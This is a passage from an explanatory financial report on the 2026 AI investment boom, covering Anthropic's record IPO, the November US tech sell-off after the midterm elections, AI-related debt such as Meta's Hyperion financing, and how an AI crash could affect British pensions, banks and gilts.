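The gap would then shrink and disappear in the sixth year, when Alphabet would record $134bn of depreciation on either assumption. Choosing a longer life only delays the cost, which makes profits look better for as long as spending is growing. For similar reasons, Kevin Webb, a financial planner, suggests in Kiplinger's *Are We in an AI Earnings Bubble?* that people should worry less about share prices and more about the quality of the earnings behind them.

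Six years may be a reasonable estimate of a chip's useful life. While computing power is scarce, an old chip that still works can earn money, even if a new one does the same job with less electricity. Better software can also make old chips more productive. But if the shortage ends, customers will prefer newer chips, and owners may have to switch off the old ones long before they break. The six-year figure is therefore partly a forecast of demand, and it would prove too long just as sales were falling.

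### Anthropic's share offering

On 19 November Anthropic listed its shares on the American exchange Nasdaq. Strong demand allowed it to charge $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78, as Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported. It sold 980 million shares and raised $81.3bn, the most ever raised in an initial public offering. The previous record was the $75bn SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

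Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* that the offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5tn, compared with $965bn when it last raised money privately, in May. The first-day prices in the table are from *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Terrats (2026) recorded the later fall below the offer price in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, and Forlini recorded the recovery.

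| Time | Share price | Approximate value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November | $83 | $1.5tn |
| Start of trading, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.0tn |
| Close, 19 November | just over $97 | $1.75tn |
| Low point, within a week | below $83 | below $1.5tn |
| 4 December | about $120 | $2.2tn |

Investors put a record sum into Anthropic's offering in a bad market, with American share indexes hitting seven-month lows on the day its shares began trading. The shares rose by 17% that day, a fairly restrained gain compared with that of Netscape's shares, which more than doubled on their first day in 1995.

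It is much weaker evidence that the price is right. Anthropic sold only about a twentieth of its shares, and the people trading them set the value of the whole company. Between the low point and 4 December they raised that value by at least $700bn, although no new quarterly results came out in that time. Investors may have learned something else, such as OpenAI's difficulties, but a price that moves this much in under two weeks is poor evidence of what a company is worth.

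At $2.2tn, Anthropic is valued at about 32 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Alphabet, after its fall in October, was valued at roughly 20 times its yearly operating profit. At Alphabet's multiple, Anthropic would need a yearly operating profit of $110bn to be worth $2.2tn. With a 30% profit margin, that would take about $370bn in yearly revenue, between five and six times the present rate. Growth of that size is plausible for a company that has just grown twelvefold in a year. Keeping 30% as profit may be harder, because costs are falling 13-fold a year and free models are a few months behind.

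Furman also suggested that even a small chance of Anthropic coming to dominate the world economy could justify the price. A 10% chance of being worth $22tn is worth $2.2tn, even if the company would otherwise be worth nothing. This is logically sound, but the same reasoning could be used to defend almost any price, and nobody could prove it wrong for years. It also cannot justify every developer's price at once, since only one can dominate.

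### Whether a bubble could be useful

Some people think AI is a bubble and are fairly relaxed about it. The economist Brad DeLong calls it a "Bubble-Plus" in *Yes* (2025) and thinks the "plus" makes a substantial difference. The usual argument is that bubbles pay for things that society goes on using after investors have lost their money. Britain kept the railways it built in the 1840s, and the fibre-optic cable that bankrupted its owners after 2000 later carried cheap internet video.

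This argument is a defence of the boom but not of the share prices, because its premise is that shareholders will lose money. It is also weaker for AI than for railways or cables, because chips go out of date much faster. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for only about six years.

The other $35 goes on data centres, which Alphabet expects to use for seven to 40 years. A later owner could fill an empty building with new chips, but that would be expensive. Project Syndicate's *Why AI Is Unlike Previous Tech Booms* (2026) argues that AI's need for investment will not fade as the industry matures and may even grow. Software and the skills people have learned would cost less to preserve after a crash. Anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model could keep running it even if its developer went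 bankrupt.

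## The US technology sell-off of early November 2026

American technology shares had been falling for about a month when Bailey spoke in Zurich. The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record on 6 October 2026 and was nearly 12% lower by 5 November. More than 40% of that loss came on 5 November, two days after voters elected a Democratic Congress and rejected data centres in a series of local votes.

### From the election to the sell-off

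On 3 November the Democrats won back the Senate and the House of Representatives, along with many state governorships. Voters in 10 states also decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, by a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

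Most investors seemed pleased with the election at first. On 4 November the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, rose 3%, its best performance after a midterm election since 1982, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Oil prices also fell nearly 9% that day, which helps most companies. But many AI shares fell, and chipmakers were falling again the next morning, according to the Associated Press' *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026).

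Most other shares rose early on 5 November but soon lost those gains. The closing figures below are from the Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Adding each day's fall back to the close gives the level on 4 November.

| Index | Close, 4 November | Fall in points | Close, 5 November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | 25,736.52 | 1,421.52 | 24,315.00 | 5.5% |
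| S&P 500 | 7,688.62 | 334.89 | 7,353.73 | 4.4% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 53,356.12 | 1,833.06 | 51,523.06 | 3.4% |

The Nasdaq was now in a correction, 11.9% below its record. The S&P 500 was only about 6% below its October record. The Dow had gained so much on 4 November that it ended the next day only about half a per cent below its election-day level.

The Nasdaq 100, which covers the biggest companies in the Nasdaq Composite, fell by 6.4%. The loss in market value was $2.5tn according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), and $2.3tn according to Stanciuc. These figures imply that the companies were worth about $39tn or $36tn the day before, so the sources disagree about the starting value, not the percentage fall. Some reports gave larger sums because they covered more shares. City AM's figure of more than £2.4tn,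 for example, was for the whole US stock market.

This was the worst day for both the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq since April 2025, when President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs caused even bigger falls. The headline of Oreskovic (2026), *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, goes further, but the article makes that comparison only for the Philadelphia Semiconductor index, which tracks 30 large chip companies. At midday that index was heading for its worst day since March 2020. It had been down by as much as 11.2%, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), and it closed 12% down. The headline is therefore probably true of chip shares but not of technology shares as a whole.

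### Which companies fell most

The companies that supply or build data centres fell much further than the companies that pay for most of them.

| Company | Main link to AI | Fall on 5 November, at the close |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Chips | 17.3% |
| Nebius | Neocloud | 15% |
| CoreWeave | Neocloud | 9.8% |
| Nvidia | Chips | 9.3% |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | 7.5% |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | 3.6% |
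| Amazon | Hyperscaler | 2.2% |
| Alphabet | Hyperscaler | 2.2% |

The three hyperscalers (very large cloud-computing companies) in the table all fell by less than the S&P 500. Micron, one of the three biggest makers of memory chips, was down roughly 14% at midday. Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN, which run data centres, each closed more than 14% lower.

Nvidia's fall lowered the S&P 500 the most because of the company's size. It left the shares down 2.6% for the year, barely five weeks after the company had reached a record value of about $5.7tn. But the shares had risen by about 239% in 2023, 171% in 2024 and 39% in 2025, so they were still worth roughly 12 times as much as at the end of 2022.

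AppLovin, an advertising technology company, gained 31% despite the sell-off after reporting higher profits than analysts expected. Losses also varied outside the United States. South Korea's main index, which depends heavily on memory-chip companies, fell by 5.3%, while London's FTSE 100 fell by 0.4%. London closes hours before New York, so the FTSE figure excludes part of the sell-off.

### The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt

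CoreWeave's lenders were worried too, as shown by the rising price of credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default. On 5 November, five-year swaps on CoreWeave's debt reached a record 1,267.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a year, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence data in the Reuters story. At that price, insuring $10m of the debt cost about $1.27m a year. Swaps on the chipmaker Intel's debt also reached a record, but the same cover cost only about $150,000 a year.

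The price gives a rough idea of how likely default is. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, a common assumption, the insurer breaks even when

yearly chance of default × 60% = 12.68%

so the yearly chance of default is about 21%. If the chance stays the same every year, CoreWeave has only about a one-in-three chance of getting through five years without defaulting.

This is almost certainly too gloomy. Insurers want a profit for taking on the risk, so they charge more than their expected losses. Banks that have lent to CoreWeave may also buy the insurance, which pushes up the price even if their opinion of the company has not changed. Even if half the price were profit, though, the chance of default would still be about 10% a year. A company with that risk has to pay a lot to borrow, and CoreWeave's business depends on borrowing.

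### Why investors sold

Analysts offered four main explanations: Democrats might regulate AI more strictly, local opposition might delay data centres, companies might struggle to borrow enough to build them, and AI might never earn enough to justify the cost.

Investors were probably more worried about state governments, which have more immediate power over construction, than about new federal rules. Trump can veto federal legislation until January 2029, and the Democrats would need two thirds of both houses to override him. Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, thought the Democrats' wins in governors' races mattered most, because they made a slowdown in building more likely. Dan Ives, a technology analyst who is usually optimistic, named Texas as a particular concern.

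Each local measure can stop only a few projects. Investors worried more about how unpopular the measures showed data centres had become with voters of both parties. On 4 November Dina Powell McCormick, the president of Meta, told a conference that building in America was "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler was now considering building abroad.

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity America expects to add in 2028. Reuters reported the figure without its assumptions, such as which states would pause construction, for how long, and whether the 30% includes projects that already have permits. The figure is therefore better read as an estimate of how much capacity is exposed to pauses than as a forecast of how much America will lose. It also covers only additions in 2028. Pauses would not affect data centres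 that are already running or most of those due to open in 2027.

Ives made a similar estimate. He expected at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in America to be cancelled, and thought up to 20% could face a much longer approval process. He still expected the big technology companies to spend more than $1tn in 2027, but now thought their spending growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029.

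A lasting slowdown lowers share prices much more than a delay does. If investors want to earn 8% a year, a profit that arrives one year late is worth about 7% less to them. If 30% of a chipmaker's expected profits from 2028 slipped to 2029, the value of that year's profits would fall by only about 2%, which cannot explain a 12% fall in chip shares. A small but permanent loss of growth can explain a fall that large. In the formula D / (r − g), with a required return of 8%, cutting expected growth from 5% to 4.6% a year lowers the share price by 12%. Investors who sold because of the election must have expected opposition to data centres to last well beyond 2028.

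The pattern of losses supports the construction explanation. When companies build fewer data centres, chipmakers sell fewer chips, but a hyperscaler that already owns hundreds of data centres can charge more for scarce computing. If investors had mainly come to doubt that day that AI would be profitable, Amazon and Alphabet shares should have fallen further than they did, because both companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

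But the election cannot explain most of the fall since October. By the close on 4 November, the Nasdaq had lost about 7% from its record, more than half of what it had lost by the next evening. On 22 October alone it fell by 2.6%, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). CoreWeave's shares fell by roughly 18% in the two days after the election, but they had lost at least half their value in total since 6 October, so they must have fallen by well over a third before the election. Investors may have expected a Democratic victory, so politics could have caused some of October's losses too, but it is unlikely to have caused most of them.

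Worries about borrowing are a better explanation for October. Interest rates had climbed in late summer, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds, which influences what companies pay to borrow, rose above 5.30% in October. By 5 November it had fallen to 4.84%. General borrowing costs were therefore easing when AI shares had their worst day, although CoreWeave's own position was getting worse.

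Construction delays and borrowing also make each other worse. Suppose a neocloud borrows $1bn at 10% to build a data centre. Each year of delay costs it $100m in interest, with no revenue from the building to cover it. Lenders who expect delays will charge a higher rate or refuse to lend, which stops some projects that no voter objected to. Microsoft was already tightening its oversight of some projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale (the British company planning the Essex data centre), according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters cited.

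Doubts about returns had been building for months, so they explain the timing of the sell-off least well, but they probably made investors quicker to sell when other bad news arrived. Ted Parkhill, who runs an investment firm, said the market was "moving from the promise of AI to the price of AI". He still expected AI to transform the world, but thought some shares were too expensive.

### Bailey's speech and the following weeks

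Share prices were recovering on 9 November. According to *Bailey warns AI may not ‘live up’ to market expectations* (Alencar, 2026), the indexes of both main New York exchanges were up by more than 2% during the day. But Nvidia fell by 5% because of a scandal involving its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

City AM and EconoTimes quoted nothing about the sell-off from Bailey's lecture that evening. Alencar wrote that the speech came against a backdrop of huge losses, but that was the reporter's own comparison. Bailey had been warning about AI share prices since August and had said in October that not everybody wins. The sell-off made his warning more newsworthy, but there is no sign that it prompted it. He had also spoken to the press on 5 November, when the Bank of England raised interest rates, but the "encouraging news" he mentioned then was about the Middle East.

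The recovery did not last. The Nasdaq closes below come from the 5 November reports, EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Drop Exposes Questions Over AI Spending and Power Demand* (2026), ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

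| Date | Nasdaq Composite at the close | Distance below the 6 October record |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November | 25,737 | about 7% |
| 5 November | 24,315 | about 12% |
| 13 November | 25,136 | about 9% |
| 16 November | 24,510 | about 11% |
| 19 November | 23,879 | about 13% |
| 27 November | 24,130 | about 13% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | about 12% |

Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia gave no reason. The S&P 500 fell that day and on each of the next five trading days. The Nasdaq dropped by 2.5% on 16 November, which put it back in correction territory.

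The next day Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled to $115.8bn. Shares still kept falling, and on 19 November more than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 lost value, even as investors welcomed Anthropic's record share offering. Nvidia's quarter had ended on 25 October, so its results were evidence of strong demand for chips before the election, but not of whether the US would let companies build the data centres needed to house them.

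Stocks were erratic in late November. Troise (2026) reported in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* that the week ending on 27 November was Wall Street's best in more than a year. Yet the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were on course for their worst November since 2008. Revell (2026) reported in *Stocks wrap up negative November on a positive note* that shares rose again on the last day of the month.

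On 4 December the Nasdaq fell by 2.4%. This time the bad news was about AI companies themselves. OpenAI's revenue was well below its target, and senators had questioned Huang, whom Nvidia had since reinstated, about chips that ended up in China. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years. AMD lost 8.0%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). But an hour before the close more shares in the S&P 500 were rising than falling, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The losses were much more concentrated in technology than in November.

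### A bubble, a political risk or ordinary volatility

The fall on 5 November was unusually large. The VIX, an index based on the prices of options on the S&P 500, measures how much investors expect share prices to move. It closed at 27.45, more than 65% higher than the day before, so it must have closed below 17 on 4 November. A VIX of 17 implies typical daily movements of about 1%, and the S&P 500 fell by more than four times that.

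Corrections in the Nasdaq are much more common. The index fell by at least 10% from a recent high in each of the four previous years, and it reached new records within a few months of the 2023 and 2024 corrections. Adam Turnquist, a strategist at LPL Financial, also said that expected volatility had not reached the extremes that historically go with panic selling. The VIX, which measures expected volatility, went above 50 in April 2025 and above 80 in March 2020.

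Prices since then do not look much like a burst bubble either, so far. A month after the sell-off, the Nasdaq was 0.5% below its 5 November close, the S&P 500 was down 0.8% and the Dow was down 1.5%. If investors had been abandoning AI, the Nasdaq should have done worse than the other two. The rise in the ten-year government bond yield, from 4.84% back to about 5%, probably contributed to the small losses in all three.

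The dot-com crash began much faster, with the Nasdaq losing about a third of its value in the five weeks after its March 2000 peak, compared with 12% in the first month this time. But by early September 2000 it had recovered more than half of that loss, and it then fell by another 74%. One fairly stable month therefore does not guarantee that the worst is over.

A burst bubble is most plausible among the neoclouds. CoreWeave and Nebius lost at least half their value in a month, and the price of insurance against CoreWeave's failure implied that lenders took that risk seriously. But this was a bubble only if the earlier share prices were too high for what these companies go on to earn, which nobody can know yet. A burst bubble is less plausible among the hyperscalers, whose shares fell little on 5 November and whose older businesses are very profitable.

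A change in political risk best explains how most AI shares moved on 5 November, while financing worries explain more of the moves in October and doubts about returns explain more of those in early December. The political explanation will be fairly easy to test, because most of the newly elected governors take office in January 2027 and companies will soon find out whether states issue permits more slowly. If the feared pauses don't come and chip shares still stay low, investors were probably worried about something other than the election.

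## AI debt and how a crash would reach Britain

The November sell-off cost shareholders trillions of dollars, but the Bank of England found limited effects on other markets. Whether a bigger fall would do more damage depends largely on how much of their AI spending companies have funded with debt, and on who lent them the money.

Suppose a company builds a data centre for £100m and its value later falls to £70m. If shareholders paid for all of it, they lose £30m and nobody else loses anything directly. If shareholders put in £20m and the company borrowed the other £80m, the fall wipes out the shareholders' £20m, and the lender loses £10m if the company defaults. If the lender had itself borrowed £72m of the £80m it lent, its £10m loss is more than the £8m of its own money, so it fails too. Its creditors, who may never have heard of the data centre, then lose £2m.

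Debt also makes it harder for a company to wait for customers. Its shareholders may be able to wait five years, but it has to pay interest on its debt on the agreed dates.

On 1 October Bailey told the BBC that the Bank was watching the money going into AI "very carefully", Dina reported. He said in the same interview that "not everybody always wins". That is a bigger problem for lenders than for shareholders, because lenders earn only interest from the companies that succeed. For example, a shareholder who puts £100 into each of five AI companies makes £100 overall if four of the holdings become worthless and the fifth rises to £600. A lender that lends each company £100 at 8% interest gets only £108 back from the successful one. If it recovers £40 from each of the others, it ends up with £268 from the £500 it lent.

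A Bank research note had said a year earlier that a fall in AI share prices would not necessarily be severe for financial stability, but that debt, "hidden or otherwise", could make it worse, according to MLex's *More debt financing for AI infrastructure could test financial stability, BOE warns* (2025).

### Who pays for a data centre

Hyperion, a group of data centres that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is an example of debt that is hard to see. In October 2025 Meta announced a deal to finance the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections, which would cost about $27bn. Meta could have borrowed the money in its own name, but it brought in Blue Owl, an American investment firm that specialises in private credit (loans made by investment funds) and property.

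| Role | Who | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A joint venture | 80% belongs to funds run by Blue Owl and 20% to Meta |
| Borrower | Beignet Investor, a company that holds the Blue Owl funds' stake | About $27bn of bonds, repayable by 2049, at 6.58% interest |
| Lenders | Bond investors, mainly the fund manager PIMCO | PIMCO took about $18bn |
| Tenant | Meta | Leases of four years, which it can extend |

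Beignet is a special purpose vehicle, a company set up for a single deal. It owes about $1.8bn a year in interest on its bonds, which Meta's rent is meant to cover. The interest rate was roughly one percentage point higher than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, which adds about $270m a year. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet and can leave the lease after four years.

Suppose Meta does leave, when Beignet still owes $26bn, and the buildings are worth only $16bn to anyone else. Blue Owl's investors lose their stake, and the bondholders are $10bn short. But Meta has also promised to make a payment if it leaves within the first 16 years and the buildings have lost too much value. The bondholders' loss is then

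debt − value of the buildings − Meta's payment

If Meta pays the full $10bn, they lose nothing. If the cap on the guarantee limited the payment to $6bn, they would lose $4bn.

The bondholders are therefore relying mainly on Meta, which is very profitable. The arrangement is riskier for Meta than the short lease suggests. Meta would probably leave only if it needed much less computing than planned, and other companies would probably need less then too, so the buildings would be worth little. Meta would have to pay out on the guarantee in a year when its other AI investments were also doing badly.

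Lenders to other projects have weaker protection. The tenant may be a neocloud instead of Meta, and a promise to cover losses is worth little from a company like CoreWeave, because the cost of insuring its debt against default hit a record in November. Banks also lend directly, especially for construction. In autumn 2025 a group led by JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG arranged about $38bn of loans for two American sites that the developer Vantage was building for Oracle, which planned to supply computing to OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent, and the banks would depend on Oracle to pay it.

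British savers can be lenders in these deals without knowing it. A pension fund that invests in a global corporate bond fund may hold a small part of Hyperion's debt.

### The $450bn figure

Companies around the world had issued about $450bn of AI-related debt in 2026 by early September, more than double the total for 2025. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) of the committee's 25 September meeting gives this figure, and Dina reported it alongside Bailey's interview. It measures new borrowing, without adding earlier debts or subtracting repayments. It also covers lenders worldwide, so it does not show how much British lenders could lose.

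By 29 November the total had grown to $599bn, against $226bn in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026) ("Global AI-related debt issuance reaches $599bn so far this year, more than double the 2025 total"). Half of $450bn is $225bn, almost exactly that 2025 total, so the two counts probably use the same or very similar data. Most of the $599bn came from investment-grade borrowers, which credit-rating agencies consider unlikely to default. The rest came from riskier bonds, loans to companies that already had a lot of debt, and private credit.

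Companies issued $80bn of this debt in November, more than in any other month of 2026 except June. They kept borrowing despite the fall in AI shares, which is the strongest sign so far that lenders still trust most of the industry.

But lenders were charging more. Some American data-centre developers had to offer yields of up to 7.2% even on investment-grade bonds, the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn reported in October, citing Bloomberg. The cost of insuring Meta's and Oracle's debt had also risen sharply.

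Several other totals are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Measure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds from cloud companies and data-centre developers | nearly $368bn | January to late October 2026 |
| Hyperscalers' AI-related bonds | more than $305bn | Bank of England estimate for all of 2026 |
| Federal Reserve measure of AI-related debt | more than $680bn | Public deals and some bonds that only large institutions can buy, but not fully private placements |
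| Hyperscalers' debts and commitments | more than $4tn | Everything owed or promised, from any year |

The Federal Reserve figure is from EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). It is higher than $599bn even though it excludes fully private placements, so the Fed presumably defines AI-related debt more broadly.

The Bank published the $305bn and $4tn estimates in its *Financial Stability Report* on 26 November. The bonds amount to about 8% of the year's investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The industry, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government.

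EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) points out that the $4tn measures obligations, not losses, and includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans as well as debt. Many of these payments are years away, and the companies will get computing or buildings in exchange. Adding the $4tn to the $599bn would count many of this year's bonds twice, because the $4tn already includes debt that hyperscalers have issued.

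Even so, the Bank has good reason to worry about commitments that do not appear as debt. A lender can look up how much Meta has borrowed, but would find it much harder to work out what Meta would owe under dozens of guarantees if demand for AI fell. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought this made trouble in one market more likely to spread to others.

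### Pensions and savings

A crash would reach Britain most directly through share prices. Worldwide share funds, which many workplace pensions use, keep roughly two thirds of their money in American shares. A worker with a £50,000 pension pot, 80% of it in such a fund, has about £27,000 in American shares. If the five largest companies make up 30% of the American market, as they did in late 2025, about £8,000 of that is in those five. If their shares fall by 40% and nothing else changes, she loses £3,200, or about 6% of her pot. If all American shares fall by 40%, she loses nearly £11,000, or about 21%.

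Exchange rates could reduce or increase British investors' losses. Investors often buy dollars in a crisis, which can raise the dollar against the pound and make American shares worth more in pounds. If American shares fell by 40% but a dollar bought 10% more pounds, a British investor holding them would lose 34%. But a crash that started in American technology might weaken the dollar instead, making British losses bigger.

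A worker of 30 has decades to recover from a crash, but someone about to retire may not have enough time. Older pension schemes that promise a fixed income are less exposed to shares because they hold mostly bonds, and the employer has to make up any shortfall. These losses alone would not threaten the financial system, because pension savers cannot demand their money back overnight as bank depositors can. The losses would matter mainly because people who feel poorer spend less.

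### Banks and private credit

UK banks could lose money on loans to AI companies or to the funds that finance them. Loans to funds are usually safer. Suppose a private credit fund has made £100m of loans, using £60m borrowed from a bank and £40m from its investors. The investors take the first £40m of losses, so the bank loses money only if the fund loses more than 40% of what it lent.

This protection weakens if the fund has been slow to admit its losses. Private loans are rarely sold, so funds estimate the loans' value. If the £100m of loans is really worth £70m, the investors' cushion is £10m instead of £40m, and the bank may not know. Several banks may also have lent to different funds that depend on the same tenant, and each bank may think its own risk is small.

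A crash could also hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI. The Bank has estimated that businesses owned by private equity funds, which buy whole companies, employ about 10% of Britain's private-sector workers and owe up to 15% of its corporate debt. Many of these businesses borrow from private credit funds. If investors pulled out of those funds after losses on data centres in Texas, a British care-home chain might struggle to renew its loan.

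So far there are few signs of this in UK banks' results. Bad loans stayed low in the second quarter and the banks' return on tangible equity, a measure of profit relative to shareholders' money, rose to 17.1%, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). But low losses during a boom are weak evidence of how banks would fare in a crash, because borrowers can repay old loans with new ones as long as lenders are willing.

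### Forced selling

A fall in AI shares could also raise the British government's borrowing costs through hedge funds. Many of these funds buy British government bonds, known as gilts, with short-term loans from the repo market, using the gilts as security. Their leveraged activity in that market reached a record of nearly £100bn in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025). A small number of mostly American-managed funds accounted for most of it and had to renew their loans very often.

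If lenders ask a fund to put up £2 of its own money for every £100 of gilts, it can hold £1bn of gilts with £20m. If lenders become nervous and ask for £4 instead, the fund must find another £20m or sell half its gilts. A fund that has just lost heavily on AI shares will find it harder to raise the cash. If many funds sell at once, gilt prices fall, lenders become more nervous and the funds have to sell more. City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets* quotes the Bank's warning of "a feedback loop of further forced selling".

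Something similar happened in Britain in the autumn of 2022, when pension funds that had borrowed to increase their holdings of gilts had to sell them as prices fell. The Bank bought about £19bn of gilts to stop these sales from pushing prices down further.

This autumn provided a small test of the danger. According to the Bank of England, hedge funds reducing their debts helped to push up French government bond yields, but little of the pressure spread to gilts, which traded normally. Funds also cut some of their AI bets, with little effect on other markets. This is encouraging, but both shocks were much smaller than a crash on the scale of 2000 would be. Hedge funds' net borrowing against gilts has fallen somewhat since July, though their leverage is still high by historical standards.

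### Dearer borrowing

The Bank thinks AI companies' borrowing may already be pushing up interest rates worldwide, because they are competing with governments and other businesses for the same savings. By late October, Amazon had become the world's fourth-largest bond issuer, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy, according to Wallstreetcn.

The British government sells roughly £300bn of gilts a year. If AI borrowing added a quarter of a percentage point to the interest rate, the extra cost would be

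0.25% × £300bn = £750m

a year on each year's gilts, for as long as they last. After four years of this, the government would be paying an extra £3bn a year. The quarter point is only an assumption. Energy prices, inflation and government deficits also push up interest rates, and the Bank gives no estimate of AI's share.

A crash would partly reverse this effect, because AI companies would borrow less and frightened investors usually prefer government bonds. Gilt yields could therefore fall, unless forced selling by hedge funds pushed them up first. Risky companies would fare worse. Lenders have already been demanding a larger premium from lower-rated AI borrowers, EconoTimes reported. If they did the same to other businesses, a British company might have to renew £100m of debt at 9% instead of 7%, which would add £2m a year to its interest bill.

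### Lost work and spending

Some of the damage would not depend on lenders. If all of this year's new AI activity disappeared, GDP would be about 0.3% lower. Programmers who work for American technology companies would probably be affected first.

Households' losses on shares could have a bigger effect. If households lost £500bn and cut their spending by 4p for each pound lost, they would spend £20bn less, or about 0.7% of Britain's annual GDP of roughly £3tn. Some of that would have gone on imports, so British output would fall by less.

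### How bad a crash could be

The published estimates vary mainly because they are based on crashes of different sizes. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook Update* of January 2026 estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter lending, would take about 0.4 percentage points off world growth, then forecast at 3.3% for the year. That would be a slowdown, but not a world recession.

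Writing in The Economist in October 2025, Gita Gopinath, the IMF's former second-in-command, considered a much worse case, in which shares fell as far as they did after 2000. She estimated that American households would lose about $20tn and foreign investors more than $15tn. The fall in household spending would take about two percentage points off American growth, before counting any drop in investment. On her figures, Americans would cut their spending by nearly 4 cents for each dollar they lost.

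She did not give a figure for Britain, but her numbers allow a rough estimate. The foreign losses equal about 20% of the rest of the world's GDP. The same share of Britain's GDP would be £600bn, and if people cut spending by 4p for each pound lost, spending would fall by £24bn, or about 0.8% of GDP. This could be too high, since much of the money is in pensions that people rarely check, or too low, because Britain has unusually large investments abroad for its size and the calculation leaves out bank losses, forced selling and cancelled investment.

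An AI crash would therefore probably cause a recession in Britain if the economy was already weak, but the fall in share prices would not produce a financial crisis like 2008 unless the lenders failed too.

### Why the damage might be limited

The biggest borrowers could pay for most of their investment without borrowing. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta still had positive combined free cash flow in the year to September. They borrowed partly because the cash was unevenly spread among them and partly because they also pay dividends and buy back shares. Neil Sun, a portfolio manager at RBC Global Asset Management, said the companies were in good shape and demand for computing was "still very strong", according to a Chinese-language report by Wallstreetcn.

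That combined cash flow has shrunk by more than two thirds in a year, so this argument is getting weaker. Deals like Hyperion also keep some construction costs out of the companies' own capital expenditure. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5tn over five years, with about half of it coming from outside investors and lenders, mostly as debt. Hyperscalers would pay for much of the rest from their own cash.

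If AI revenue fell short of their expectations, the hyperscalers could cut investment and their cash flow would quickly recover, which would protect their bondholders. But chipmakers, neoclouds and data-centre developers would lose orders, and many of them have debts they can repay only if the building continues. Defaults would be most likely among these weaker borrowers.

UK banks are also much stronger than they were in 2008. Regulators judge a bank's strength by comparing its capital with its risk-weighted assets. Capital is money from shareholders and past profits, and it absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. Risk-weighted assets are a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Major UK banks' ratio of top-quality capital to risk-weighted assets is about three times what it was before the crisis.

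The best evidence that this would be enough is the Bank's 2025 stress test of the seven largest lenders. It assumed the British economy shrank by 5%, unemployment rose to 8.5% and house prices fell by 28%. The banks' average ratio of top-quality capital fell from 14.5% to 11.0%, and they could have kept lending. That recession is far deeper than the estimates above imply for an AI crash. But a bank stress test cannot show how hedge funds and private credit funds would react. The Bank launched a separate exercise on private markets in December 2025.

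The FPC has meanwhile been easing some bank capital requirements. In December 2025 it cut its benchmark for the banking system's capital needs from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. In November 2026 it kept the 13% benchmark and planned to lower some capital floors, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). The committee has also kept a separate buffer at 2%, which it can reduce in a crisis so that banks keep lending.

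A proposed change to the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets regardless of risk, is more directly relevant to AI shares. It could let UK banks with large trading businesses expand their balance sheets by around 5%. Financial News reported that the FPC itself judged that banks might use some of this room to lend more to hedge funds that buy shares, which would make a sharp fall in share prices more likely and expose the banks to losses. UK banks are well protected now, but the change could leave them less protected before a crash.

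### Figures that would settle the question

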